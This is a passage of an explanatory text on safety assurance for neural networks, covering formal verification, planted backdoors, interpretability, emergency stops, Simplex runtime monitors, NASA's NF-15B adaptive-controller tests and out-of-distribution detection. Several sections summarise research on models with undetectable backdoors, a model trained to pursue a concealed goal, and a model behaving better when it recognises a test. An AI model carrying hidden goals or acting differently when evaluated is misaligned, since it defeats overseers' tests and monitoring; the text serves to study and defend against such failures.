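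Some researchers have tried to specify more realistic changes. One set of queries in the competition tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves, but the movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set uses a second network to generate pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, so one proof can cover a range of distances and surroundings. The competition's winner settled 20 of these 21 queries. However, the proofs cover only pictures the second network can generate, and someone would have to show that these include everything a real camera might record.

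Properties are easier to write once other software has turned the pictures into a list of objects. Cheng and colleagues verified networks that receive 84 numbers about a car, its neighbours and the road, and suggest how the car should move. The networks must never suggest a fast move to the left when another vehicle is on that side. For five networks trained on the same data, the highest leftward speed they could suggest in this situation ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second, and not all of them met the requirement. Verification took five seconds for the smallest network and nearly four hours for one with four layers of 50 neurons. A test drive might not have provided this useful evidence. But the proof assumes that the list of neighbours is correct, and in the Tempe crash the software had already failed at the earlier classification stage.

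Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, find the same difficulty with automatic emergency braking. The safety requirement is easy to state. Braking from any state in a known safe set must lead to another state in that set. But the open road is hard to describe, and conditions may also change after the design is finished.

What counts as good perception may even change within a single task. Forsberg and colleagues describe a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway. During the approach, the system must avoid false detections, because the worst mistake is to take a motorway for the runway. Close to the ground, it must above all avoid missing an obstacle on the runway, and a few false alarms matter less. Engineers can write both requirements in words, but "runway" and "obstacle" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian".

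### Faults that no efficient test can find

Someone may also have hidden a fault in a network on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an untrustworthy contractor hired to train a network could hide a fault that no efficient test would reveal, if the tester can run the network on any inputs but cannot examine its weights. The contractor could then change the network's answer to any input by altering that input slightly. "Efficient" here means that the time needed does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which internet security already depends on.

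Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for testers who can examine the weights, but only for two simple kinds of network with randomly chosen internal weights, and on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. This means that no efficient verifier can prove that small input changes are harmless, even in an honest network of this kind. Such a verifier could tell the honest network from a faulty one, which the theorem rules out.

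These theorems concern deliberate sabotage and do not imply that honest training creates such faults by accident. The fault should almost never appear in ordinary driving, since only specially altered inputs trigger it. It matters most to a hospital or carmaker that buys a network from a supplier it cannot fully trust. Later work by Goldwasser and other colleagues suggests that a customer can sometimes remove such a fault without detecting it.

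### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid many of these problems by not using black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A person can directly follow the reasoning of an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a points score.

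Rudin objects to the common practice of keeping a black-box model and adding a second model to explain it. An explanation that always matched the original would make the original unnecessary, while one that sometimes differs is wrong for some inputs, and users do not know which. She also disputes the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. In one example, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in American courts. People who can read a model can also notice when it relies on the wrong information. Rudin mentions a network that used the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition.

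Rudin's case is strongest for data that already consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure. A safety engineer with such data should probably try a readable model first, because people can check its rules against what they know. For images, which are harder, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of stored training images and show the user the closest matches. An ordinary neural network still decides what counts as similar, though. For obstacle detection, nobody has yet shown that a fully readable model can equal the best black boxes, so Rudin's condition of equal performance is not met.

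### Evidence from inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out how existing black boxes reach their answers. Much of their recent work concerns large language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the steps one model took to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a plausible story about the network, because they predicted the effect of an intervention and then observed it.

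For safety, the main weakness of this method is its limited coverage. Lindsey and colleagues reported that it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. The model added two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit, but when asked how, it described the method taught in school. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a model's explanation of itself describes how it works.

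Interpretability can help people find faults that ordinary questioning misses. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Because the successful teams also searched the training data, their success was not due to interpretability alone. The teams also knew that there was something to find, which an assessor of a real product would not.

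Anthropic has used similar methods to check whether a model's good test results depend partly on its recognising the test. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company reported that when it weakened the internal activity associated with that recognition, undesirable behaviour became more frequent in some cases.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into recognisable features, detected harmful requests less well than a much simpler classifier trained on the same activity. Such a classifier can work well even if nobody understands the rest of the network, so an assessor would have to validate it like any other learned detector, with test cases that resemble those expected in use.

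## What an emergency stop is, and when stopping is dangerous

If testing and analysis leave serious doubt about a network, the next step is to control it while it runs. The most familiar control is the red emergency stop button on factory machines. Engineers have detailed rules for that button, and many of these rules also apply to neural networks.

### The button on a machine

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the main international standard for emergency stops. It covers dangers to people, the machine and the work in progress. The stop must be available at all times and in every operating mode. Once someone has pressed the button, no start command may take effect until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset itself must not start the machine.

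Because stopping can also do harm, ISO also requires that the stop create no additional hazard. Some parts of the machine may therefore need to stay powered. For example, a magnetic chuck holds a piece of metal in place while a tool cuts it, and shutting off the chuck's power could send the piece flying. The stop also must not disable other protection, such as equipment that frees trapped people or puts out fires. Designers must work this out in advance, so that the person at the button can press it without considering the effects. The standard does not apply to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

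A second standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and divides stops into three categories. *Stop Categories*, a page from a Universal Robots manual, applies them to a robot arm, but they suit other machines equally well.

- A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A small conveyor belt can stop this way, because friction halts it almost at once.
- A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled standstill and then cuts the power. This suits a robot arm swinging a heavy car door, because its motors can slow the arm before they lose power.
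- A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled standstill but leaves the power on. A robot arm can hold its position this way while a worker loads the next part.

An emergency stop is either category 0 or category 1. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* lets the installer select either, while Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*, a trade article on the equivalent American standard, treats an emergency stop as category 1. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's glossary entry, rules out category 2 when there is danger. Category 2 leaves the power on, so a further fault could set the machine moving again. Category 0 would be a poor choice for a car at speed, because a car without motor power rolls on for hundreds of metres. The car needs something like category 1, with brakes and steering working until it stops.

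Several other functions also halt a machine, and people often confuse them with an emergency stop.

| Function | What starts it | Example | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal shutdown | An operator or the control program, at the end of a job | A welding robot finishes a seam and parks its arm | An ordinary start command |
| Interlock | An unsafe condition | A press cannot run while its guard door is open | An ordinary start command, once the door is shut |
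| Automatic protective stop | A sensor | A robot halts when a scanner detects a person nearby | A restart, once the area is clear |
| Emergency stop | One deliberate human action | A worker hits the red button when a colleague's sleeve catches | A deliberate reset, then a separate start command |
| Temporary intervention | A person | A driver pauses automatic parking while children walk past | Automatically, or when the person allows it |

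Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, illustrates the last and least familiar of these with the automatic brake assistant in lorries, which can brake needlessly when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch the assistant off at such places and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that would suspend it for a set time, after which it would resume and signal that it had done so. Automatic resumption works well for a nuisance like this, but in an emergency it could restart a machine while somebody is still caught in it.

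### An addition to other protection

ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids using it as a substitute for other safeguards. An emergency stop helps only if somebody notices the danger, can reach the button and decides to press it in time, whereas a guard over a saw blade protects even a worker who has not noticed the danger. By the time somebody presses the button, the accident may already have begun.

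This rule is awkward for the argument about neural networks, in which the emergency stop is supposed to make up for missing evidence about the network. In a factory, the stop supplements guards and interlocks that should already keep the risk low without it. If a developer gave a car a pedestrian detector of doubtful reliability and no other protection than a red button, the button would be the kind of substitute that ISO forbids.

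The reason for the rule in ISO 13850 applies at least as strongly to driverless cars as to the machinery the standard was written for, because the person has less time to react than most factory workers and no fence separates the car from the public. An emergency stop can therefore support a safety claim only together with protection that works without waiting for a person, such as an automatic monitor.

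### A stop function for an AI application

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the machinery rules to AI. Their guideline is a catalogue for developers and assessors from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. If an application has a high need for protection on safety grounds, the catalogue requires a stop function that

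- has priority over all the application's other functions,
- shuts down every danger arising from the parts that the application controls,
- gives people a way to control dangers arising from the application,
- stays active until someone resets it, and
- allows a reset only by explicit confirmation.

The list is based on ISO 10218-1, a standard for industrial robots. A developer who lets only certain people use the stop must justify the restriction in terms of the risks.

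Poretschkin and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown can be risky, so their catalogue calls for developers to instruct users in the consequences of intervening. ISO 13850, by contrast, calls for a button that people can press without considering the consequences. The difference probably comes from where the systems work. A machine builder usually knows where the machine will stand and can make stopping harmless there, but the developer of a driverless car cannot do so for every bridge, tunnel and level crossing, so whoever has the button must sometimes judge whether stopping is safe.

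An emergency stop cannot be relied on to meet any of these requirements if it works by sending the network a command to stop. Suppose the stop button in a driverless car sent the driving network an extra input signal, and the developers had trained the network to brake whenever it received that signal. Braking on command would then be another learned behaviour, and the developers would face the same difficulties as with pedestrian detection in showing that it worked with every possible camera image. People would also tend to press the button in unusual situations, where a network's behaviour is hardest to predict.

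The button should therefore act on the brakes through a separate, conventional circuit, and the network's commands should have no effect until someone resets the stop. The circuit also needs its own hardware, because if the stop signal passes through the computer that runs the network, a single crash can disable both the network and the stop.

Safety equipment in chemical plants is commonly designed so that a loss of power or signal triggers a shutdown, as the law professor Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026). A broken wire then causes a needless stop, which is usually better than a stop button that does nothing. But even a separate stop path can be vulnerable if it contains software. Perez describes Triton, malware found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state, and investigators discovered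 it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### How far a car travels before it stops

Even a perfect stop path cannot stop a car instantly. If a car travels at speed v, brakes with constant deceleration a, and starts to brake t seconds after the danger appears, its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking firmly at 6 m/s² travels 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 metres, between the start of braking and the stop. A person who needs 1.5 seconds to react adds 30 metres, for a total of about 63. An automatic device that reacts in 0.2 seconds adds only 4 metres, for a total of about 37.

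At the point where the automatic device would have stopped the car, the person has been braking for only 7 metres, and the car is still moving at nearly 18 metres per second (64 km/h). To stop within the same 37 metres, the person would have to drive at no more than 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h. Each additional tenth of a second of delay adds 2 metres at the original speed, so a remote supervisor whose video arrives half a second late would need about 73 metres.

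Perez says that no rule can shorten the time a train takes to brake, but regulators can set speed limits at which its brakes are good enough. A developer who relies on a human to stop a car could likewise limit the car's speed. A low limit may be acceptable for a delivery robot on a pavement, but hardly for a taxi on a motorway.

The 1.5-second figure also applies only to a person who is already watching the road. A manual stop therefore offers little protection to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. It is much more useful for dangers that develop over several seconds or longer, such as a car that has started down the wrong side of the road, or one that has hit something and must not move again.

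### When standstill is not safe

An emergency stop is useful only if the system can reach a safe state. In the lecture slides *Towards using ML in critical applications*, Pataricza distinguishes fail-stop systems from fail-operational ones. A fail-stop system is safe when switched off, so it needs only to detect an error and stop. A fail-operational system must keep providing its service after an error, perhaps in a reduced form, because switching it off is unsafe. This is harder to achieve, because something else must take over the service once the error is detected.

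Poretschkin and colleagues contrast a robot vacuum cleaner, which is fail-stop (it can simply stop when something goes wrong), with a moving driverless vehicle, which may have to slow down gradually and warn other road users. An aircraft in flight cannot stop. If an approach to the runway goes wrong, the pilot's safe option is to apply power and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. A ventilator that stops leaves the patient without air, so switching off a faulty controller helps only if a simpler controller or a nurse with a hand pump takes over.

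Process plants are between these extremes because they can stop safely, but only in the right order. Perez explains that a running plant controls heat, pressure and reactive material, and that an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Engineers therefore plan the shutdown and provide several layers of protection, from an operator's response to an alarm, through automatic shutdown, to relief valves and physical containment. A single button can still start the sequence, as ISO 13850 allows, but conventional equipment has to carry it out without help from the neural network, because the person who pressed the button no longer trusts it.

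For fail-operational systems, an emergency stop can only mean taking the network off the controls, and how well it works depends on whatever takes over. The best course may also change from moment to moment. In an example from Poretschkin and colleagues, a car may briefly disregard an object whose position has become too uncertain if the object was last known to be far enough away for the car's speed. Otherwise, the car should take a step such as braking immediately. Poretschkin and colleagues also ask developers to state the greatest damage they would accept while the system is moving to its safe state, which requires them to acknowledge that the move may hurt someone.

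### Two failures on the streets of San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over out of traffic. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 6 metres before stopping. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after similar collisions.

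Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. In this case, staying still was clearly safer. The car chose between the two based on how it classified the collision, so a perception error led directly to the wrong safety response.

ISO's rule that a stopped machine must stay stopped until a person resets it would have kept the car where it was. But the car had made an ordinary automatic stop, so nothing prevented it from starting the next manoeuvre. Nobody was on board to press a button, and the car moved off again so quickly that remote staff had little chance to intervene. Requiring a person's approval before a car moves again after any collision that might have injured someone would sometimes block a lane, but such collisions are rare enough that the requirement seems worthwhile.

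Two years later, driverless taxis caused problems by standing still. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's taxis stopped at dark junctions and added to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service that evening. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may go, and so many asked at once that some answers came late. Cruise had a related failure in June 2022, when a group of its taxis lost contact with the company's servers and blocked a street for hours.

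A stop that is safe for one vehicle may not be safe for a fleet. One taxi waiting at a dark junction is a minor nuisance because other drivers can go round it, but dozens waiting at once can hold up fire engines during a city-wide emergency. Perez describes the same difficulty on railways, where halting one train affects the trains behind it, so drivers and controllers have to coordinate the stop.

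Suppose a fleet has 500 cars, and each needs one minute of remote help from a person every two hours. On average, about four people are busy helping. If a power cut means each car needs help every ten minutes instead, the average rises to 50. An operator who plans for cars getting stuck independently will therefore have far too few staff when they all get stuck for the same reason.

After the blackout, Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. Fewer cars should stall as a result, but the change also removes some human checks, so the cars will rely more on the network's decisions at these junctions.

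### A stop nobody presses, and a stop pressed wrongly

People may not use an emergency stop even where stopping is clearly safe. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Perez reports that surveillance video shows people passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on, and nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

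An escalator is about the easiest case for an emergency stop. The danger was visible, anyone was allowed to press the button, and stopping would have made McCluskey safer. After his death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding passengers to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign and the publicity about McCluskey's death may have helped, but two incidents are too few to tell.

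Training does not remove the problem. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study of unstable landing approaches, such as those where the aircraft is too fast or too high. Airlines require pilots to break off the landing in these cases, and pilots have the authority and equipment to do so, but they do it only about 3 percent of the time.

The opposite failure is pressing the stop without good reason. An escalator's emergency stop halts the steps at once, which can throw riders off balance, so ordinary halts use a gentler "glide stop" that stops them within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). Washington's transit authority used to avoid drawing attention to its emergency stop buttons for fear of pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them.

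Designers can prevent some accidental presses. ISO provides for protective shrouds around emergency stop devices, and the European Commission describes devices protected against unintended activation, mainly for mobile and construction machinery. But such protection may also make the button a little harder to find or press in an emergency.

The two failures pull in opposite directions, and a simple calculation shows what the balance depends on. Suppose a supervisor believes there is a probability p that a danger is real. Pressing averts a harm of size H if it is real and causes a loss of size S if it is not. Pressing then does more good than harm on average if pH is greater than (1 − p)S, which means

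p > S/(S + H)

If a needless stop is a hundredth as bad as the harm it might avert, the supervisor should press the button whenever the probability of that harm is above about 1 percent. If it is a tenth as bad, the threshold rises to about 9 percent. ISO's requirement that nobody should have to consider the effects before pressing in effect requires designers to keep the harm from a needless stop very small.

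Herrmann argues that many systems fail to do this. Because an emergency stop can cause a costly interruption and a slow restart, he says, people tend to avoid it, let the process run on and work around it. He gives no data, but the claim is plausible and consistent with the calculation. He may even understate the problem. Someone who often takes the blame for lost production after pressing the stop, but does not suffer the harm of not pressing it, may wait until the danger is almost certain. Restart costs cannot explain what happened at Davis station, though, since the passers-by would not have had to pay them.

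Herrmann recommends a temporary intervention for situations that do not call for a full stop. A supervisor who can slow or pause a system with little disruption is likely to act earlier and on weaker evidence. But if the system has both controls, the supervisor must choose between them quickly, and a pause that ends by itself is the wrong choice if someone is trapped. A pause that lasts until a person ends it would avoid that danger and could still make restarting easy.

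## Automatic monitors and fallback controllers

Because a person may not press an emergency stop in time, engineers often leave the first response to a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the network while it runs. When the monitor detects trouble, it hands control to a fallback controller, a simpler system that engineers have verified by conventional means.

### The Simplex design

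The best-known version of this arrangement is the Simplex architecture. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to install new control software while a plant keeps running, and applied it to a semiconductor manufacturing machine. Lui Sha, a co-author, later described the general idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller, which is new and complex, should keep the aircraft within limits where a second controller, based on the older and simpler Boeing 747 design, could still fly it.

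The monitor has to distinguish states that are merely allowed from states that are recoverable. A state is recoverable only if the fallback controller can keep the system safe from that state onward. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is still allowed, but no controller can prevent the crash.

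One control cycle has four steps:

1. The network proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates the state that this action would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still recover from that state.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the fallback controller takes over.

Suppose a car is moving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, can brake at 6 m/s², and has a monitor that checks the network's commands ten times a second. The car needs 33.3 metres to stop. At 37 metres from the lorry, the network outputs a command to hold speed. The monitor allows this because the car will be 35 metres away at the next check and could still stop. At that check the network outputs the same command, which would bring the car to 33 metres, too close to stop. The monitor rejects it, and the fallback controller brakes and stops the car 1.7 metres short of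 the lorry. Real designs need a larger margin because brakes take time to act and sensors are inexact.

The unverified controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio three times for him to pull up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system installed less than two years earlier calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled it level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The instructor had noticed the danger in time but could not control the other aircraft.

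Designs differ in what happens after a monitor switches to the fallback controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional design the fallback controller keeps control permanently. Their own version retrains the network during operation and can return control to it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also describes a monitor that switches back once the system is safe and stable. Automatic return differs from the rule for emergency stops, which requires a person to reset the machine. It seems reasonable after a network has briefly reached a limit, but less so when nobody knows why it did.

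### What the guarantee depends on

The monitor can treat the network as a black box because it does not depend on how the network chose its action. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the monitor becomes no harder as the network grows, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the network. This largely removes the testing problem that retraining creates, at least for the dangers the monitor covers.

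The proof relies on a model of the machine. If the road in the example is icy and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the monitor will still wait until 35 metres, and the car will hit the lorry at about 50 km/h. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) is designed to deal with physical faults that change how a machine responds. It adds a second trigger, based on how far the machine's behaviour departs from the model, and a fallback controller that tolerates some of these changes.

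The monitor and the fallback controller must also keep running when the network's software fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash stops the monitor or the fallback, that protection is lost. Sha suggests building the trusted parts directly into a hardware chip, where an operating-system fault cannot affect them.

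Some machines have no fallback controller simple enough to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace proving in advance that the fallback is safe. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions, given an accurate model of the aircraft.

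### A neural network in a fighter aircraft

NASA's tests with the NF-15B, a modified F-15, are a detailed example of these ideas in a crewed aircraft. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes a network that kept learning in flight. A conventional controller worked out how to move the control surfaces, and the network added corrections whenever the aircraft didn't respond as the pilot had commanded. NASA hoped such a network could help pilots fly a damaged aircraft. For the tests, the flight computers simulated damage, for example by locking the left half of the horizontal tail at a fixed angle.

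The flight control computers were fourfold redundant, but the network ran on a single computer. The engineers therefore assumed it might command a "hardover", a rapid and sustained movement of a control surface, at any moment. Their first protection was a table of flight limits. The pilot chose one of two sets of limits, and if the aircraft went outside any of them, control returned automatically to the conventional control laws. The main limits were as follows.

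| Quantity | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack (nose relative to the airflow) | −4 to 12 degrees | −4 to 12 degrees |
| Sideslip angle | −5 to 5 degrees | −5 to 5 degrees |
| Bank angle | −90 to 90 degrees | −180 to 180 degrees |
| Roll rate | −75 to 75 degrees per second | −300 to 300 degrees per second |
| Vertical acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Speed | Mach 0.55 to 0.95 | Mach 0.55 to 0.95 |
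| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 feet | 15,000 to 35,000 feet |

Simulations showed that the table was not enough, because the monitor could use it to check whether the aircraft was in an allowed state but not whether it was about to leave that state. In a simulated nose-up hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the monitor did nothing because the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, although the engineers considered the aircraft's response unacceptable.

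The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which monitored the network's commands instead of the aircraft's motion. It placed a slowly moving window around the current command, within which the command could change as fast as the control surfaces could move. A command that kept pushing in one direction soon reached the edge of the window, where the limiter slowed it down and signaled the network to stop learning. If the command stayed at the edge for a tenth to a quarter of a second, depending on the axis, control returned to the conventional laws. In the simulated pitch hardover, the limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g. The pilots had asked that disengaging the network never add more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways to steady flight.

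The limiter was sometimes too sensitive. In a few simulations it disengaged the network almost as soon as it was switched on, mostly when the simulated damage was most severe and a pilot would most want the network's help. The engineers had used pre-programmed stick movements, and the problem went away when they replaced these with recorded movements from a human pilot, who could compensate for the reduced stability. In slides from the same year, *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, Burken and Larson count 14 occasions on which the limiter disengaged the network, without separating flights from simulations.

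People supervised the tests as well. The pilot decided when to engage the network, and engineers in the control room watched its weights on their screens. If the aircraft exceeded a limit, that limit was shown in red until the pilot reset a switch. The monitors ran 80 times a second and did not depend on anyone reacting.

In the flight that Larson and colleagues describe in most detail, the flight computers locked the left tail surface at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75, and the aircraft behaved almost exactly as the simulator had predicted. This supports the simulations of the limiter only indirectly. Larson and colleagues do not report a real hardover in flight, so the limiter's effect on one remains a simulated result.

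The tests also show that engineers can verify a system without a proof about the network itself. The team had tried to prove mathematically that the adapting system would remain stable, but Burken and Larson call the result inconclusive. The team instead verified the system by limiting the size of the network's commands. This fits the strong reading of the argument, that engineers can validate a network only together with its safeguards. The approach also depended on a fallback controller that could fly the aircraft with the simulated damage. The conventional laws might fail after worse damage, and handing control back to them would then not protect the aircraft.

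### Driverless trains and the problem of perception

The NF-15B's monitors used measurements such as speed and acceleration, which did not come from the network. In the example of the car and the lorry, the monitor needs the lorry's position. If a neural network is used to detect the lorry and misses it, the monitor will treat the road as clear, even though its own calculations are correct. The Simplex guarantee therefore works well for networks that control a machine, but is not enough by itself for networks that perceive the machine's surroundings.

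Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* that driverless freight trains could be certified today if neural networks are confined to perception. In their design, a network detects obstacles on the track and a conventional program makes every braking decision. If an obstacle is far away, the program slows the train with the ordinary brakes in case the obstacle moves, and stops the train if it doesn't. If the obstacle is too close for the ordinary brakes, the program uses the emergency brakes. The existing signalling system keeps other trains off the track, so the network only has to detect unexpected objects such as people, fallen trees and cars.

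Because the monitor cannot check perception against a known truth, the design relies on redundancy. Each detection module has two channels that work differently, for example a neural network and a conventional image-recognition program. If both detect an obstacle but give different distances, the module reports the shorter one. If their results keep differing on whether there is an obstacle, the module reports a failure, and the train slows down or a person takes over. Peleska and colleagues calculate that three such modules together would miss an obstacle less than once per 10 million hours, even using only cameras. They limit the claim to speeds up to 120 km/h because nobody has published reliable failure rates for faster trains, and they consider driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now.

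As with separately written programs, the benefit depends on the channels failing independently. If each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000, independent channels both miss the same obstacle once in a million. If the second channel misses a tenth of the obstacles that the first misses, the rate is one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. Peleska and colleagues propose testing for independence by comparing which pixels each channel relied on. This is useful evidence, but two channels can rely on different parts of a person and both fail because the whole person is in shadow. A count of joint misses would be more direct evidence, but at such low rates it would take a very long time to collect.

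Railway practice remains more cautious. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, write that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it, and not to detect obstacles on the rails. They compare the 80 to 99 percent accuracy typically sought from AI models with the far lower failure rates that railway safety standards require. Accuracy is measured per image and failures per hour, so the figures are not directly comparable, and redundancy is meant to close part of the gap. But the freight-train study is, in its own words, a "thought experiment", and its case is strongest for a machine that runs on rails and can usually stop safely, whereas a car that braked whenever two channels disagreed would endanger the traffic behind it.

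### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor tries to detect inputs that differ from the network's training data, because the network's answers to such inputs are the least trustworthy. Some of these checks are simple. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe a network that inspects photographs of welds. Experts specified the acceptable brightness and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 5 millimetres. Conventional software can check such conditions, much as the NF-15B's table did. However, a list of this kind cannot describe every unfamiliar object that may appear on a road.

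For these cases, researchers calculate an anomaly score for each input and reject the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) tried one of the simplest scores in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*. An image classifier usually gives each possible answer a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. This anomaly score is 1 minus the largest number. If a network gives "lorry" 0.95, the score is 0.05. If it gives "lorry" 0.4, "car" 0.35 and "bird" 0.25, the score is 0.6, which suggests the image may be unfamiliar.

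Henriksson and colleagues tested a monitor that gives images anomaly scores, which should be higher for unfamiliar images. They used a network that classified 91.9 percent of familiar test images correctly, and mixed in images from another collection. A common measure of such a monitor is the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The monitor achieved 0.857, so it ranked about one pair in seven the wrong way round. The test was somewhat unfair because both collections contained animals and vehicles. But the network also confidently misclassified some of the images with the very lowest anomaly scores.

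A single overall figure for a monitor's performance can mislead on safety, and Henriksson and colleagues recommend seven measures. One is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor catches when it wrongly rejects 5 percent of familiar ones. Another is how much of the input the monitor must reject before the network's error rate returns to its normal level. Even a 5 percent false alarm rate is high in practice, because a camera that takes ten images a second would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average, unless the monitor combined several images before reacting.

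Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write in 2026 that many methods now exist for detecting gradual changes in a system's inputs, citing a 2025 review. They consider it harder to decide what to do afterwards, since retraining a network and redefining its permitted conditions is slow and expensive. Detecting a gradual change is also easier than judging a single image, because the monitor can compare thousands of recent inputs with the training data. The researchers also favour networks designed so that a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output. A monitor can then calculate, for each input, how large a disturbance would change the answer, and call on a fallback or a person if it is too small. This shows whether an answer is stable, but a stable answer may still be wrong.

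There is also a theoretical limit to detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues proved that in some settings no learning method can reliably approach the best possible detector, however much training data it has. This can happen when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, a blurred shape might be a cyclist, which appears in the training images, or a mobility scooter, which does not. The best way to classify the shape depends on how common scooters are, and the training images contain no information about that. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection can be learned, so the theorem does not rule out a good monitor for a particular use, but the developer would have to justify assumptions about inputs that nobody has yet collected.

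Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably detect dangerous failures. A pedestrian in a carnival costume is unfamiliar, but she does not weaken the safety case if the network detects her anyway. The detector would also miss errors on familiar inputs, and the network in Henriksson's test got 8 percent of the familiar images wrong.

### A thousand false alarms for each true one

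Dangerous failures are rare in any system that a sensible operator would run, so even a good monitor will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a network has f false alarms and d dangerous failures per hour, and the monitor catches a share c of the failures. The number of false alarms for each true one is

f / (d × c)

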